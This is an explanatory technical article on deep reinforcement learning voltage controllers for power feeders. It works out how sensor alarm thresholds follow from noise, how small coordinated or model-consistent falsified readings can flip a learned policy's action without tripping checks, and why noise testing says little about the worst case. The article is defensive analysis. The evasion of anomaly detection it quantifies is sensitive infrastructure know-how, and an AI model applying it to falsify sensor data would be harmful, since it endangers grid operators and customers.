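# Neural controllers that change action under sensor perturbations too small to raise an alarm

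## Learned controllers, sensor noise and how alarm thresholds are set

A neural controller is a controller whose decision rule is a neural network, trained in simulation or on recorded data rather than written by an engineer. Researchers have built such controllers for power grids and for the heating and cooling of buildings. They act on sensor readings, which can be wrong because of ordinary noise, a broken sensor or deliberate falsification. To catch bad readings, plants use consistency checks, which compare a reading with the value that a physical model or another sensor predicts and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than a set threshold. The threshold has to be well above the ordinary noise, which would otherwise cause frequent false alarms. However, an error below the threshold may still change the neural network's output, so that the controller takes a different action without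 an alarm being raised.

There are three views of this problem. Better checks may be enough, the network may have to become less sensitive to its inputs, or the problem may be small because most of the changed actions do little harm. Weighing these views takes some control engineering and a little statistics. The example of keeping the voltage steady on a local power line illustrates both.

### The control loop

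The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a control loop as a system that uses sensors, controllers and actuators to manipulate a physical process. Engineers often call that process the plant. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to the controller, which computes a command from the reading and a target value. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The plant responds and the cycle repeats, anywhere from every few milliseconds to every few minutes. For control centres that collect readings from scattered sites, NIST gives example polling intervals of 5 and 60 seconds.

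The plant in the running example is a distribution feeder, the network of lines that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Voltage sags along the line when customers draw a lot of power, and it can rise where solar panels feed power in. Operators try to keep it within 5% of its nominal value, a permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (p.u.), where 1 p.u. is the nominal voltage. The controller can switch capacitor banks, which raise the voltage nearby, or move a transformer's tap changer, which alters the transformer's output voltage in small steps. It can also charge and discharge batteries.

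A conventional controller for this job can be very simple. Lakshminarayana, Karachiwala and colleagues describe one for the high-voltage grid in *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation*. It corrects a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at every step. If the target is $x_0$ and the estimated voltage is $\hat{x}$, the correction is $k(x_0 - \hat{x})$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.001 p.u. in the estimate shifts the correction by less than 0.001 p.u. A neural network has no such formula showing how far an error in its input can shift its output.

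### A policy learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning finds a decision rule by trial, error and reward, and it is called "deep" when a neural network with many layers provides the rule or its value estimates. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), lists voltage control, emergency control, household demand response and battery management among its uses in power systems. Part of the appeal is that the method needs no exact model of the power network after training, and utilities seldom have one for a distribution feeder.

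The ingredients are a state, an action, a reward and a discount factor. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, work with a standard 13-node test feeder. Their state contains the voltage at every node and phase, the capacitor positions, the charge and power of the batteries, and outside information such as the load profile. The action sets the capacitors and the battery power. The reward subtracts points for energy lost in the lines, for needless capacitor switching and for hard use of the batteries, while a separate cost keeps count of voltages outside the band. The policy is the function that maps the state to the action, and training adjusts it so as to maximise the expected sum

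$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, set $\gamma$ to 0.995 with one decision an hour over a day, so a penalty in the last hour still weighs 89% as much as the same penalty in the first. Both pairs train on a simulated feeder in *PowerGym* (2021), an open-source environment for exactly this kind of voltage control.

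Many methods work through a value function, written Q(s, a). It is the discounted sum of rewards to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The training program runs the simulator, compares the two sides of the equation for the states it meets, and nudges the left side toward the right. For a small problem a table can hold the values. A feeder has continuous voltages and many devices, and a single tap changer in Chung and Zhang's model has 33 positions, so a neural network stands in for the table.

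With discrete actions, the policy computes Q for every option and takes the one with the largest value. Chung and Zhang's controller works this way. Capacitors are on or off, the tap changer moves in steps of 0.00625 p.u., and they divide the battery's continuous range into 33 levels. Continuous actions need a different design because their possible values can't all be listed. Akter and Nazaripouya use Soft Actor-Critic, in which one network outputs the action directly and another estimates its value. The action network's output is continuous, but a fixed rule converts part of it into an on or off command for each capacitor, so there is still a switching point.

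As the readings drift, a discrete policy keeps giving the same action until the value of another action overtakes it, and then it switches abruptly. The policy's flip distance, ρ, is the smallest change in the readings that makes it choose a different action. An ordinary on/off controller also switches abruptly, but the engineer who designed it chose the switching point, knows where it is, and can leave a dead band around it so that noise does not make the device chatter. Chung and Zhang's network has four hidden layers of 512 units each, with close to 800,000 weights between the hidden layers alone, and its switching points were set by training rather than chosen by an engineer.

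### Measurement noise and the two usual checks

Any sensor's repeated readings of a constant voltage scatter around the true value, and the standard deviation of that scatter is the measurement noise, σ. Errors can be expressed in noise units, meaning multiples of σ. If the scatter follows the normal (bell) curve, about 68% of readings fall within 1σ of the true value and 99.7% within 3σ. Suppose a voltage sensor on the feeder has σ = 0.001 p.u. A single reading 0.002 p.u. too high is then off by 2σ, which is within the ordinary scatter.

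Consistency checks have to distinguish a bad reading from this scatter. They all compute a residual, the difference between the measured value and the value the check predicts, but they get the prediction from different sources.

Power-system state estimation gets it from other meters at the same moment. In the notation of Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the model is

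$$z = Hx + e ,$$

where $z$ lists the $m$ meter readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown state variables, and $e$ the measurement noise. The matrix $H$ comes from the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines. This is the linear "DC" approximation; the full equations of power flow are nonlinear. The estimator picks the state $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, giving each meter a weight of 1/σ² so that precise meters count for more. What is left over, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the residual. With each component divided by its meter's σ, the sum of squares follows a known distribution under normal operation, the chi-square distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom. The check raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds the alarm threshold τ.

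If two equally good sensors measure the same voltage and read 1.02 and 1.00 p.u., the best estimate is their average, 1.01, and the residuals are +0.01 and −0.01. The check can use only the disagreement between the sensors. The difference between two noisy readings has √2 times the standard deviation of either reading, so a threshold set at a given number of standard deviations of the difference allows an error in one sensor of about 1.4 times that many of its own standard deviations. With a single sensor there would be no disagreement to check. In general, when $m$ equals $n$, the model fits every set of readings perfectly and the residual is always zero. Akter and Nazaripouya list sparse measurements among the difficulties of real distribution networks, so this is a practical concern on feeders.

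The other common check predicts a reading from the recent past. A Kalman filter is an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the plant's state. At each step it uses a model of the plant and the latest command to forecast the next readings, then corrects the estimate when the readings arrive. The residual is the forecast error. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give its covariance matrix as

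$$\Sigma = C P C^{T} + R ,$$

where $R$ is the covariance of the measurement noise, $P$ that of the filter's own estimation error, and the matrix $C$ relates the state to the readings. The detector condenses the residuals $r$ of all $m$ sensors into one number, $r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r$. Under normal operation that number has mean $m$ and follows a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. With one sensor it is just the square of the residual measured in its own standard deviations.

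The term $CPC^{T}$ represents uncertainty in the forecast, which makes the forecast error (the residual) vary more than the sensor noise. A one-sensor example from Lakshminarayana and colleagues has measurement noise of variance 10 and process noise (the mismatch between plant and model) of variance 1. Solving the filter's equation for these values gives a residual variance of 13.7, so one standard deviation of the residual is about 1.17σ. A threshold given in standard deviations of the residual is always somewhat larger when expressed in standard deviations of the sensor noise.

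### From a false-alarm target to a threshold

In practice, someone decides how many false alarms the control room can tolerate and sets the threshold τ to match. Murguia and Ruths express this target as the average run length, the mean number of readings between false alarms, which is the reciprocal of the false-alarm rate. For the chi-square test, they give an exact formula that sets the threshold on $r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r$ to the value that a chi-square variable exceeds with probability equal to the chosen false-alarm rate.

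A sensor read every four seconds produces 648,000 readings in thirty days, so allowing one false alarm a month means a false-alarm rate of 1 in 648,000. Under a normal distribution, this is the probability of a value falling more than about 4.8 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. If the prediction is nearly exact, the residual varies about as much as the sensor noise, and the threshold τ is about 4.8σ. On the feeder with σ = 0.001 p.u., this is 0.0048 p.u., roughly three quarters of one tap-changer step and a tenth of the way from nominal voltage to the edge of the permitted band.

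| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm per reading | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1 in 22 | 88 seconds |
| 3σ | 1 in 370 | 25 minutes |
| 4σ | 1 in 16,000 | 18 hours |
| 4.8σ | 1 in 648,000 | 30 days |
| 5σ | 1 in 1.7 million | 81 days |

The tails of the normal curve fall off so steeply that, among reasonable targets, the choice of false-alarm rate has little effect on the threshold. Allowing one false alarm a day instead of one a month lowers the threshold only to 4.1σ, and allowing one a year raises it to 5.3σ. Polling every 60 seconds instead of every four, with the monthly target kept, gives 4.2σ. But halving the threshold from 4.8σ to 2.4σ would produce a false alarm about every four minutes, or more than 10,000 a month. False alarms therefore limit how sensitive a single-reading test can be made to small errors.

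Alarm thresholds have to rise as sensors are added if the total false-alarm rate is to stay the same. A plant that tests each of 100 sensors separately must raise each threshold to about 5.7σ to keep the total at one false alarm a month. Pooling the sensors into one chi-square test also makes an error in one of them harder to detect, because at the same monthly target the threshold on the squared residual rises from 23 for one sensor to 46 for ten.

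False alarms also cost more than the operator's patience. In the system that Lakshminarayana and colleagues model, an alarm triggers an automatic response. The controller may, for instance, ignore the sensors for a while and run on the model's forecast, or substitute an educated guess for the readings. These stand-ins are imperfect, so each false alarm makes the estimate of the voltage worse than it would have been with no detector installed. (Their one-sensor example uses a threshold that would produce a false alarm about every 43 minutes at four-second readings, which suits a numerical illustration better than a control room.)

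Alarm thresholds may be slightly higher than they need to be. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) starts from a threshold high enough to rule out false alarms for disturbances up to a known maximum size, then lowers it. The largest estimation error that false readings can cause falls in proportion to the threshold. In simulations of 1,000 randomly drawn systems, lowering the threshold by 25% often caused no significant rise in false alarms. But each simulation lasted only 100 seconds, so together they covered about 28 hours of operation, which is too short to reveal a rate of one false alarm a month.

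The figure of 4.8σ rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the noise follows the normal curve far out in its tails, where few engineers have enough data to check. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that noise from phasor measurement units, the fast synchronised sensors of modern grids, may not be normal, so they run some simulations with other distributions. If large errors are more common than the normal curve allows, meeting the same false-alarm target requires a higher threshold. The second assumption is that successive residuals are independent, which is true for a well-tuned Kalman filter with an accurate model but not when the model is inaccurate. So 4.8σ is a reasonable round number for a single-reading test, though real thresholds are probably above it more often than below.

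### Small errors and errors that fit the model

A false reading can pass such a check if its error is small. The threshold applies to the error plus the noise, so no exact error size separates readings that raise the alarm from those that don't. An error of 2σ in one reading trips a 4.8σ threshold about once in 400 times, and an error of 4.8σ trips it about half the time. Tests that combine sensors or accumulate evidence over many readings can detect smaller errors, especially persistent ones. But every check has a range of errors too small to stand out from the noise, and the mismatch between neural controllers and alarms arises when the flip distance ρ falls inside that range.

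Size is irrelevant if the false readings fit the model exactly. Liu and colleagues proved this for the linear model of state estimation. Let a perturbation $a$ be added to the readings, and suppose that $a = Hc$ for some vector $c$, meaning that $a$ is just the pattern of changes the meters would show if the state really had shifted by $c$. The best-fitting estimate then moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

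$$(z + a) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} + (a - Hc) = z - H\hat{x} .$$

It equals the old one, so if the original readings passed the check, the altered ones also pass, however large $c$ is. In the two-sensor example, if both sensors read 0.05 p.u. too high, they still agree with each other, and the check can only measure whether they agree.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. It requires control over the meters involved and detailed knowledge of the grid's configuration, which outsiders can rarely obtain. The proof covers only the linear approximation, and a pattern that fits the linear equations exactly will not generally fit the nonlinear ones. Still, no choice of τ helps against a perturbation of this kind, because it leaves the residual unchanged.

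Making the policy smoother does not help either. A smoother policy has a smaller Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change, so if the check keeps errors to at most τ, they can move the output by at most L × τ. This limits the effect of errors small enough to hide in the noise. But the check does not limit the error in readings that fit the model exactly, so the resulting change in the output has no such limit. The simple proportional controller described earlier is very smooth, and it too would drive the voltage down if every sensor on the feeder read 0.05 p.u. too high. That problem has to be fixed at the sensors. Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite work on choosing a set of meters and data links to protect so that changes to the remaining ones can no longer fit the model.

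## How small a change can alter the chosen action

An error too small to stand out from the noise can change the controller's action only if it reaches the policy's flip distance ρ. With $s$ for the vector of readings, $\pi$ for the policy and $\delta$ for a change in the readings, the flip distance at $s$ is

$$\rho(s) = \min\{\, \|\delta\| : \pi(s+\delta) \neq \pi(s) \,\} .$$

The total size of a change, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all sensors. Its per-sensor size, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change at any one sensor. A check that tests each reading separately depends on the per-sensor size, while a pooled chi-square test depends on something closer to the total size.

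Much of the theory comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score, just as a value-based policy picks the action with the largest Q. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, and the definition has the same form as that of ρ above.

### Deriving the flip distance

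The calculation is easy with a single voltage sensor. Suppose leaving a capacitor off is worth 0.5 more than switching it on, and this difference shrinks by 0.1 for every 0.001 p.u. drop in the reading. A drop of 0.005 p.u. then makes the two options equal, so the flip distance is 0.005 p.u., or 5σ for a sensor with σ = 0.001 p.u.

For many sensors, let $a$ be the best action at the current readings and $b$ some other action, and let $G(s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$ be the difference between their values. Its present value is $g$, which is the action gap when $b$ is the second-best action. The gradient $w$ of $G$ has one entry per sensor, the amount by which $G$ rises for each unit rise in that reading. For small changes,

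$$G(s+\delta) \approx g + w \cdot \delta ,$$

and the policy switches to $b$ when the right side falls to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of total size $\|\delta\|_2$ can lower $G$ by at most $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$. If instead no sensor may move by more than $c$, the largest possible drop is $c\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = c\,\|w\|_1$. Some change reaches the maximum in each case, so the two flip distances are

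$$\rho_2 = \frac{g}{\|w\|_2} \quad \text{in total size}, \qquad \rho_\infty = \frac{g}{\|w\|_1} \quad \text{per sensor}.$$

These formulas are exact if the Q functions are linear between the current readings and the switching point, and approximate otherwise. When sensors differ in precision, dividing each reading by its own σ first gives the distances in noise units. With more than two actions, the flip distance is the smallest distance over all the alternatives, and the nearest flip may not lead to the second-best action. For example, an alternative that trails by 0.5 with a gradient of length 10 is 0.05 away, while one that trails by 0.8 with a gradient of length 40 is 0.02 away. The same calculation works for the capacitor commands in Akter and Nazaripouya's controller, with $g$ as the distance between the network's continuous output and the value at which the command changes.

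A policy can have a large action gap and still be sensitive to small perturbations, because multiplying every Q value by ten multiplies both $g$ and $w$ by ten without moving any switching point.

### A guaranteed minimum

The gradient at the current readings may be gentle while the Q functions are much steeper a little further away, in which case the formulas above overstate the flip distance. A guarantee needs a limit on the slope everywhere. Let $L_a$ and $L_b$ be the Lipschitz constants of the two Q functions. A change of size $r$ lowers the value of $a$ by at most $L_a r$ and raises the value of $b$ by at most $L_b r$, so the order of the two cannot reverse while $(L_a + L_b)\,r$ is less than $g$. Hence

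$$\rho \geq \frac{g}{L_a + L_b} .$$

Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, proved this with one constant $L$ for all actions, which gives a radius of $g/2L$. They were trying to save computation, because a learning program that has found the best action in one state can skip every other state within that radius.

The bound can be far below the true flip distance because it allows for the two values moving in opposite directions. Suppose there are 100 sensors, and a unit rise in any one reading raises the value of $a$ by 3 and the value of $b$ by 2. The Lipschitz constants for total size are 30 and 20, so with a gap of 0.5 the guaranteed distance is 0.01. But the difference between the two values changes by only 1 per unit at each sensor, so its Lipschitz constant is 10. Using that constant instead of the two separate ones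 gives a tighter bound of 0.05, which is the true flip distance.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis also derive a Lipschitz constant for Q from the properties of the plant. If $L_r$, $L_p$ and $L_\pi$ are the constants of the reward, the plant's transitions and the policy, then

$$L_Q = \frac{L_r}{1 - \gamma L_p (1 + L_\pi)} ,$$

provided that $\gamma L_p (1+L_\pi)$ is below 1. With Chung and Zhang's discount factor of 0.995, even a policy that always does the same thing ($L_\pi = 0$) meets this condition only if the plant never drives two nearby states apart by more than about 0.5% per step. A policy that switches abruptly has no finite $L_\pi$ at all. Failing the condition does not prove that Q has no Lipschitz constant, and Rachelson and Lagoudakis suggest estimating one directly from the Q function where possible. But Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) show that in many typical problems the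 true Q function is not Lipschitz continuous.

The flip distance depends on the Q function that the network computes, though, and an ordinary network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant. If the true Q values jump somewhere, a network that closely reproduces the jump must be very steep there, which makes its Lipschitz constant so large that the guaranteed distance is too small to be of much use.

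### One hundred sensors

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions using 100 sensors. The gap is 0.5 and every entry of $w$ is 1, so changing any one reading changes the gap by the same amount. Each sensor has independent noise with σ = 0.01.

In ordinary operation, some of the 100 errors are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. To flip the action, noise has to lower the gap by 0.5, which is five standard deviations. This happens about 3 times in 10 million readings, or about once every five months at one reading every four seconds.

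The effects of a coordinated change add up across sensors instead of cancelling. If every reading is too low by 0.005, the gap falls by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 and the two actions tie. Each sensor is then off by only 0.5σ, about a tenth of the single-reading alarm threshold of 4.8σ. The formulas give the same result, since $\|w\|_2 = 10$ and $\|w\|_1 = 100$ make the flip distance 0.05 in total size and 0.005 per sensor. Ordinary noise has a total size of about 0.1 at any moment, so the flipping change is only half as large and matters only because of its direction.

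(A coordinated change of exactly 0.5σ brings the gap to zero before noise, and noise then decides the outcome, so the action flips about half the time. At 0.7σ per sensor it flips 98% of the time.)

How small a change can alter the chosen action depends on how many sensors have real weight in the decision. In every row of the table below, the gap is 0.5 and noise moves it by 0.1, so noise flips the action equally rarely.

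| Sensors with equal weight | Weight of each | Flips from noise alone | Coordinated change that flips the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 in 10 million | 5σ |
| 4 | 5 | 3 in 10 million | 2.5σ per sensor |
| 25 | 2 | 3 in 10 million | 1σ per sensor |
| 100 | 1 | 3 in 10 million | 0.5σ per sensor |
| 400 | 0.5 | 3 in 10 million | 0.25σ per sensor |

A policy that relies on one sensor has a flip distance just above the 4.8σ threshold, while one that spreads the same sensitivity over 100 sensors has a flip distance far below it. The ratio of $\|w\|_1$ to $\|w\|_2$ measures how much this spreading lowers the flip distance. It ranges from 1, when a single sensor has all the weight, to √n, when all n sensors have equal weight. But if only 10 of the 100 equally weighted sensors are wrong, each has to be off by 5σ to produce a tie.

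The estimate that noise rarely flips the action assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Sensors that share a power supply, a reference signal or an ambient temperature may have correlated errors. With a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of sensors, noise would move the gap by 0.33 instead of 0.1 and flip the action about once in 15 readings, often enough for engineers to notice quickly.

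### Why passing a noise test proves little

An engineer might test the 100-sensor policy by adding simulated noise to recorded readings and counting how often the action changes. With a million noisy readings, the expected number of changes is 0.3, so the test would find none three times out of four. A shift of 0.5σ in each sensor could still change the action.

Even a longer test can fail to reveal that a small coordinated error would flip the action. If the gap were 0.8, ordinary noise would flip the action about 6 times in 10¹⁶ readings, so a test with a trillion readings would almost certainly find nothing. No feasible test with ordinary noise could distinguish this policy from one with a gap of 4.8. Yet a coordinated error of 0.8σ per sensor is enough to flip the first policy's action, while the second policy withstands errors up to 4.8σ per sensor, which is the alarm threshold.

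Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, a perturbation in a random direction usually has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label. The same holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface where the chosen label changes, curves gently enough. In the 100-sensor example, the median size needed is 0.74 in a random direction and 0.05 in the worst direction, while ordinary noise has size 0.1. They call this a blessing of dimensionality, since a classifier can be robust to random noise even for images very close to the boundary. It also means that a plant's years of trouble-free operation with noisy sensors are weak evidence that its controller would withstand falsified readings.

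They also treat a case between random and worst-case perturbations, in which the worst-case perturbation is restricted to a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. It must then be about √(d/m) times as large as the unrestricted worst case. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, that factor is only ten, so a mostly random perturbation can still be small.

Noise tests are more informative if the added noise is stronger than the real noise. Doubling σ to 0.02 in the 100-sensor example raises the flip rate to one in 161, which a short test can measure. The flip distance then follows from a formula that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply to image classifiers. If the decision boundary is flat and noise of standard deviation σ flips the choice with probability μ, the total distance to the nearest flip is exactly

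$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For μ = 1/161, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is −2.5, so the distance is 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05, the right answer.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula works for them. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error. Most of the images lay close to the line the formula predicts. For a flat boundary, an error rate of 1% in noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. In an image with 3,072 input values, noise of that strength has a typical total size of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the error. They therefore argue that nearby worst-case errors need no strange explanation, because their distance is about what the error rate in noise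 implies.

This supports using strong noise as a quick first test, but the evidence comes from image networks with thousands of inputs, and there were exceptions. One network trained to resist small worst-case perturbations of handwritten digits was 78% accurate in random noise at σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network was 97% accurate. Ranking policies by their performance in noise could therefore give a different order from ranking them by flip distance.

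### What noise does imply about the worst case

The formula for flat boundaries is also a limit that holds for boundaries of any shape, by a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $E$ be the set of readings at which the policy chooses a different action than it would without noise, and suppose noise lands in $E$ with probability μ, at most one half. Ford and colleagues use the theorem in this form:

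$$\text{median distance from a noisy reading to } E \;\leq\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) .$$

If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ flips the action on a fraction μ of readings, at least half of the noisy readings lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of one that flips it, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound on the total size of the change is 2.33σ when noise flips the action 1% of the time and 4.75σ when it does so one time in a million. The bound grows so slowly as flips become rarer that any policy with a measurable flip rate has flips nearby. A flat boundary between actions reaches the bound exactly, and with any other shape and the same flip rate, the typical noisy reading is at the same distance from a flip or closer.

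The theorem does not cover the noise-free reading. For example, a policy might change its action only when the 100 readings together are a total distance of more than 11.7σ from some central point. If the noise-free reading is at that point, noise flips the action about 1% of the time, but the nearest flip is 11.7σ away instead of 2.33σ. The theorem's result for noisy readings is more useful because a real controller acts on those.

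The bound is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest flip, so flips may be much nearer. A network could choose a different action within a thin layer of readings and the original action on both sides of it. If the layer is 0.1σ from the noise-free reading and slightly less than a millionth of σ thick, noise moves the reading into it about 3 times in 10 million, as often as noise crosses the boundary in the 100-sensor example. The bound is 5σ in both cases, but the typical noisy reading is only about 0.7σ from the layer. A layer that thin would have no practical effect, since sensors report a limited number of digits, but regions that are narrow in several directions at once can be much wider and still be just as hard for random noise to hit.

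Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and their network labelled it a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary with that error rate would be 0.246 from the photograph. A search found a poodle error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But another search found an input at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, that the network labelled an indri, a kind of lemur.

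Ordinary training gives no protection against such regions, because it minimises the average error in Q, and a narrow region where Q is badly wrong adds almost nothing to that average. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a decision problem in which a Q function can be as close to the true one as desired on average, and choose a worse action in only a tiny share of states, yet still have a harmful flip within a given distance ε of almost every state. If the error in Q is small everywhere in this problem, harmful flips are possible only in a share of states of about 2ε, next to the one place where the best action really changes.

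That proof shows that such functions exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Ford and colleagues found that in the five image networks they examined, the typical distance from a noisy image to an error was close to the theoretical maximum, which suggests that narrow regions were not the usual cause of errors. Noise also limits the effect of a narrow region. If an error enters before the noise, for instance when something physically disturbs the sensor, the noise will usually move the reading out of the region. A false value that replaces the finished reading has no noise added to it, so narrow regions matter mainly for falsified data.

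### Every switching policy has states with no margin

Some states have a flip distance of zero, and no training method can remove them without making the policy constant. If the possible readings form a connected range, such as all voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. at every node, and the policy chooses different actions at two readings $s_1$ and $s_2$, then the action must change at some point on the straight line between them. Readings arbitrarily close to that point have different actions, so an arbitrarily small change is enough to flip the action there. If Q is continuous, two actions have equal values at that point and the action gap is zero.

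Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, describes an optimal policy entirely in these terms. It divides the states into regions, one for each action, and the decision boundary consists of the points where neighbouring regions meet. Pokou's subject is how many queries it takes to reconstruct a policy from its decisions, but some of the measures he defines, such as the total area of the boundary and the number of separate pieces in each region, also bear on flip distance. For a small distance $r$, the share of states with a flip distance below $r$ is roughly

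$$\frac{2r \times \text{area of the boundary}}{\text{volume of the state space}} .$$

A policy whose regions break up into many pieces has more boundary, so more of its states are close to a flip.

A simple tap-changer rule might move one step for every 0.00625 p.u. of voltage error. With σ = 0.001 p.u. as before, about 16% of all voltages then lie within 0.5σ of a switching point. Flips at these points are between neighbouring tap positions, and counting them does not show how much harm they do. The example shows that a small flip distance in some states is normal for any switching controller, including those written by hand. The share of such states matters, as do how often the plant visits them and whether they lie where the best action really changes.

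Li and colleagues think these states are rarer. They proved that a perturbation of size ε can change the truly best action only in states within ε of a tie between actions or a jump in Q, and they argue that ties are nearly absent in most complex environments. They estimate the volume of the affected states at about $\varepsilon^d$ for a state space of $d$ dimensions. That estimate is right for isolated tie points, but if Q is continuous and the best action varies between states, ties must separate the regions where different actions are best, and these ties generally form a surface. The affected volume is then proportional to ε, as in their own example, where the affected share is 2ε. This share is still small for small ε, provided the surface is not too large.

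### Shorter control intervals

Action gaps also depend on how often the controller acts. If a controller chooses the wrong capacitor setting and has to keep it for an hour, the feeder has the wrong voltage for an hour. If it can choose again after a minute, the wrong voltage need last only a minute, so the difference in value between the right and wrong choices is about a sixtieth as large.

Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the general relation, which goes back to earlier work. Let $h$ be the control interval, $Q_h(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ for one interval and then following the policy, and $V(s)$ the value of following the policy throughout. For small $h$,

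$$Q_h(s,a) - V(s) \approx h \, c(s,a) ,$$

where $c(s,a)$ does not depend on $h$. All the action values approach $V(s)$, and the gaps between them shrink in proportion to $h$.

If the Q-values were exact, shortening the decision interval $h$ would not change the flip distance, which is the ratio of the gap to its gradient, because both shrink in proportion to $h$. But errors in the network's estimate of Q need not shrink with the gap. Suppose that in the 100-sensor example the true gap is 0.5 and the true weights are 1 for an interval of one hour, and that the network's error adds 0.1 to each weight whatever the interval. With hourly decisions the flip distance is 0.5/110, or 0.45σ per sensor, which is close to the exact value. With decisions every minute the true gap is 0.0083 and the true weights are 0.017, so the network's weights are 0.117 and the flip distance falls to 0.07σ. Most of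 the policy's sensitivity now comes from the network's errors. Noise alone would flip the chosen action about a quarter of the time, so the problem would be obvious in operation.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate the effect of errors in Q with an agent that can eat a cake or abstain. Eating it brings an immediate reward but leads, with probability one half, to a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε, so an estimate that is off by ε can produce a policy that always eats the cake. They changed the learning rule so that the value of a worse action includes the loss from repeating it for as long as the state stays the same. In the cake problem, this nearly doubles the gap between the two actions' values when γ is close to 1, without changing which action is best. They also tested the new rule on a simulated bicycle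 with time steps of a hundredth of a second, where a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. The new rule needed fewer rounds of computation than the standard rule to produce policies that balanced the bicycle and reached the goal.

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that no Q function exists in the limit of continuous time. It also reports experiments with neural networks in which standard deep Q-learning performs worse as the time step $h$ shrinks, while a method designed for short steps performs much better. The usual remedy is to learn the rescaled advantage, $(Q_h - V)/h$, because its gaps between actions do not shrink with $h$. Wiltzer and colleagues found a further difficulty for methods that learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of its mean. The distributions for different actions also converge as $h$ shrinks, but only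 in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$, so the differences between their means become small compared with their other differences.

These results concern errors in Q, and none of the experiments measured flip distance. A larger action gap makes the policy less sensitive to its readings only if the gradient grows more slowly than the gap. Still, a policy that decides once an hour, like Chung and Zhang's, probably has an easier learning problem in this respect than one that acts every few seconds. A fixed penalty for each switching operation, like the one for capacitors in Akter and Nazaripouya's reward, also helps. It does not shrink with the decision interval, so it preserves the action gap wherever the best choice is to leave the device alone.

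## The case that better consistency checks are enough

A threshold on one sensor at one moment is a weak check, so engineers could improve their alarms before changing the policy. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) surveyed research on detecting falsified data in control systems. The vast majority of it used tests based only on the current residual, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

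Defences built for neural policies can be just as basic. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) train a network to reconstruct the sensor readings of simulated robots in normal operation. If the reconstruction error at any sensor exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and another network replaces the flagged readings with an estimate of the true ones. Despite the simple check, the defended robots performed about as well as robots whose policies had been retrained on perturbed readings. The main attraction of relying on checks is that the original policy stays unchanged, so it loses none of its performance in normal operation.

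### Three tests on the same readings

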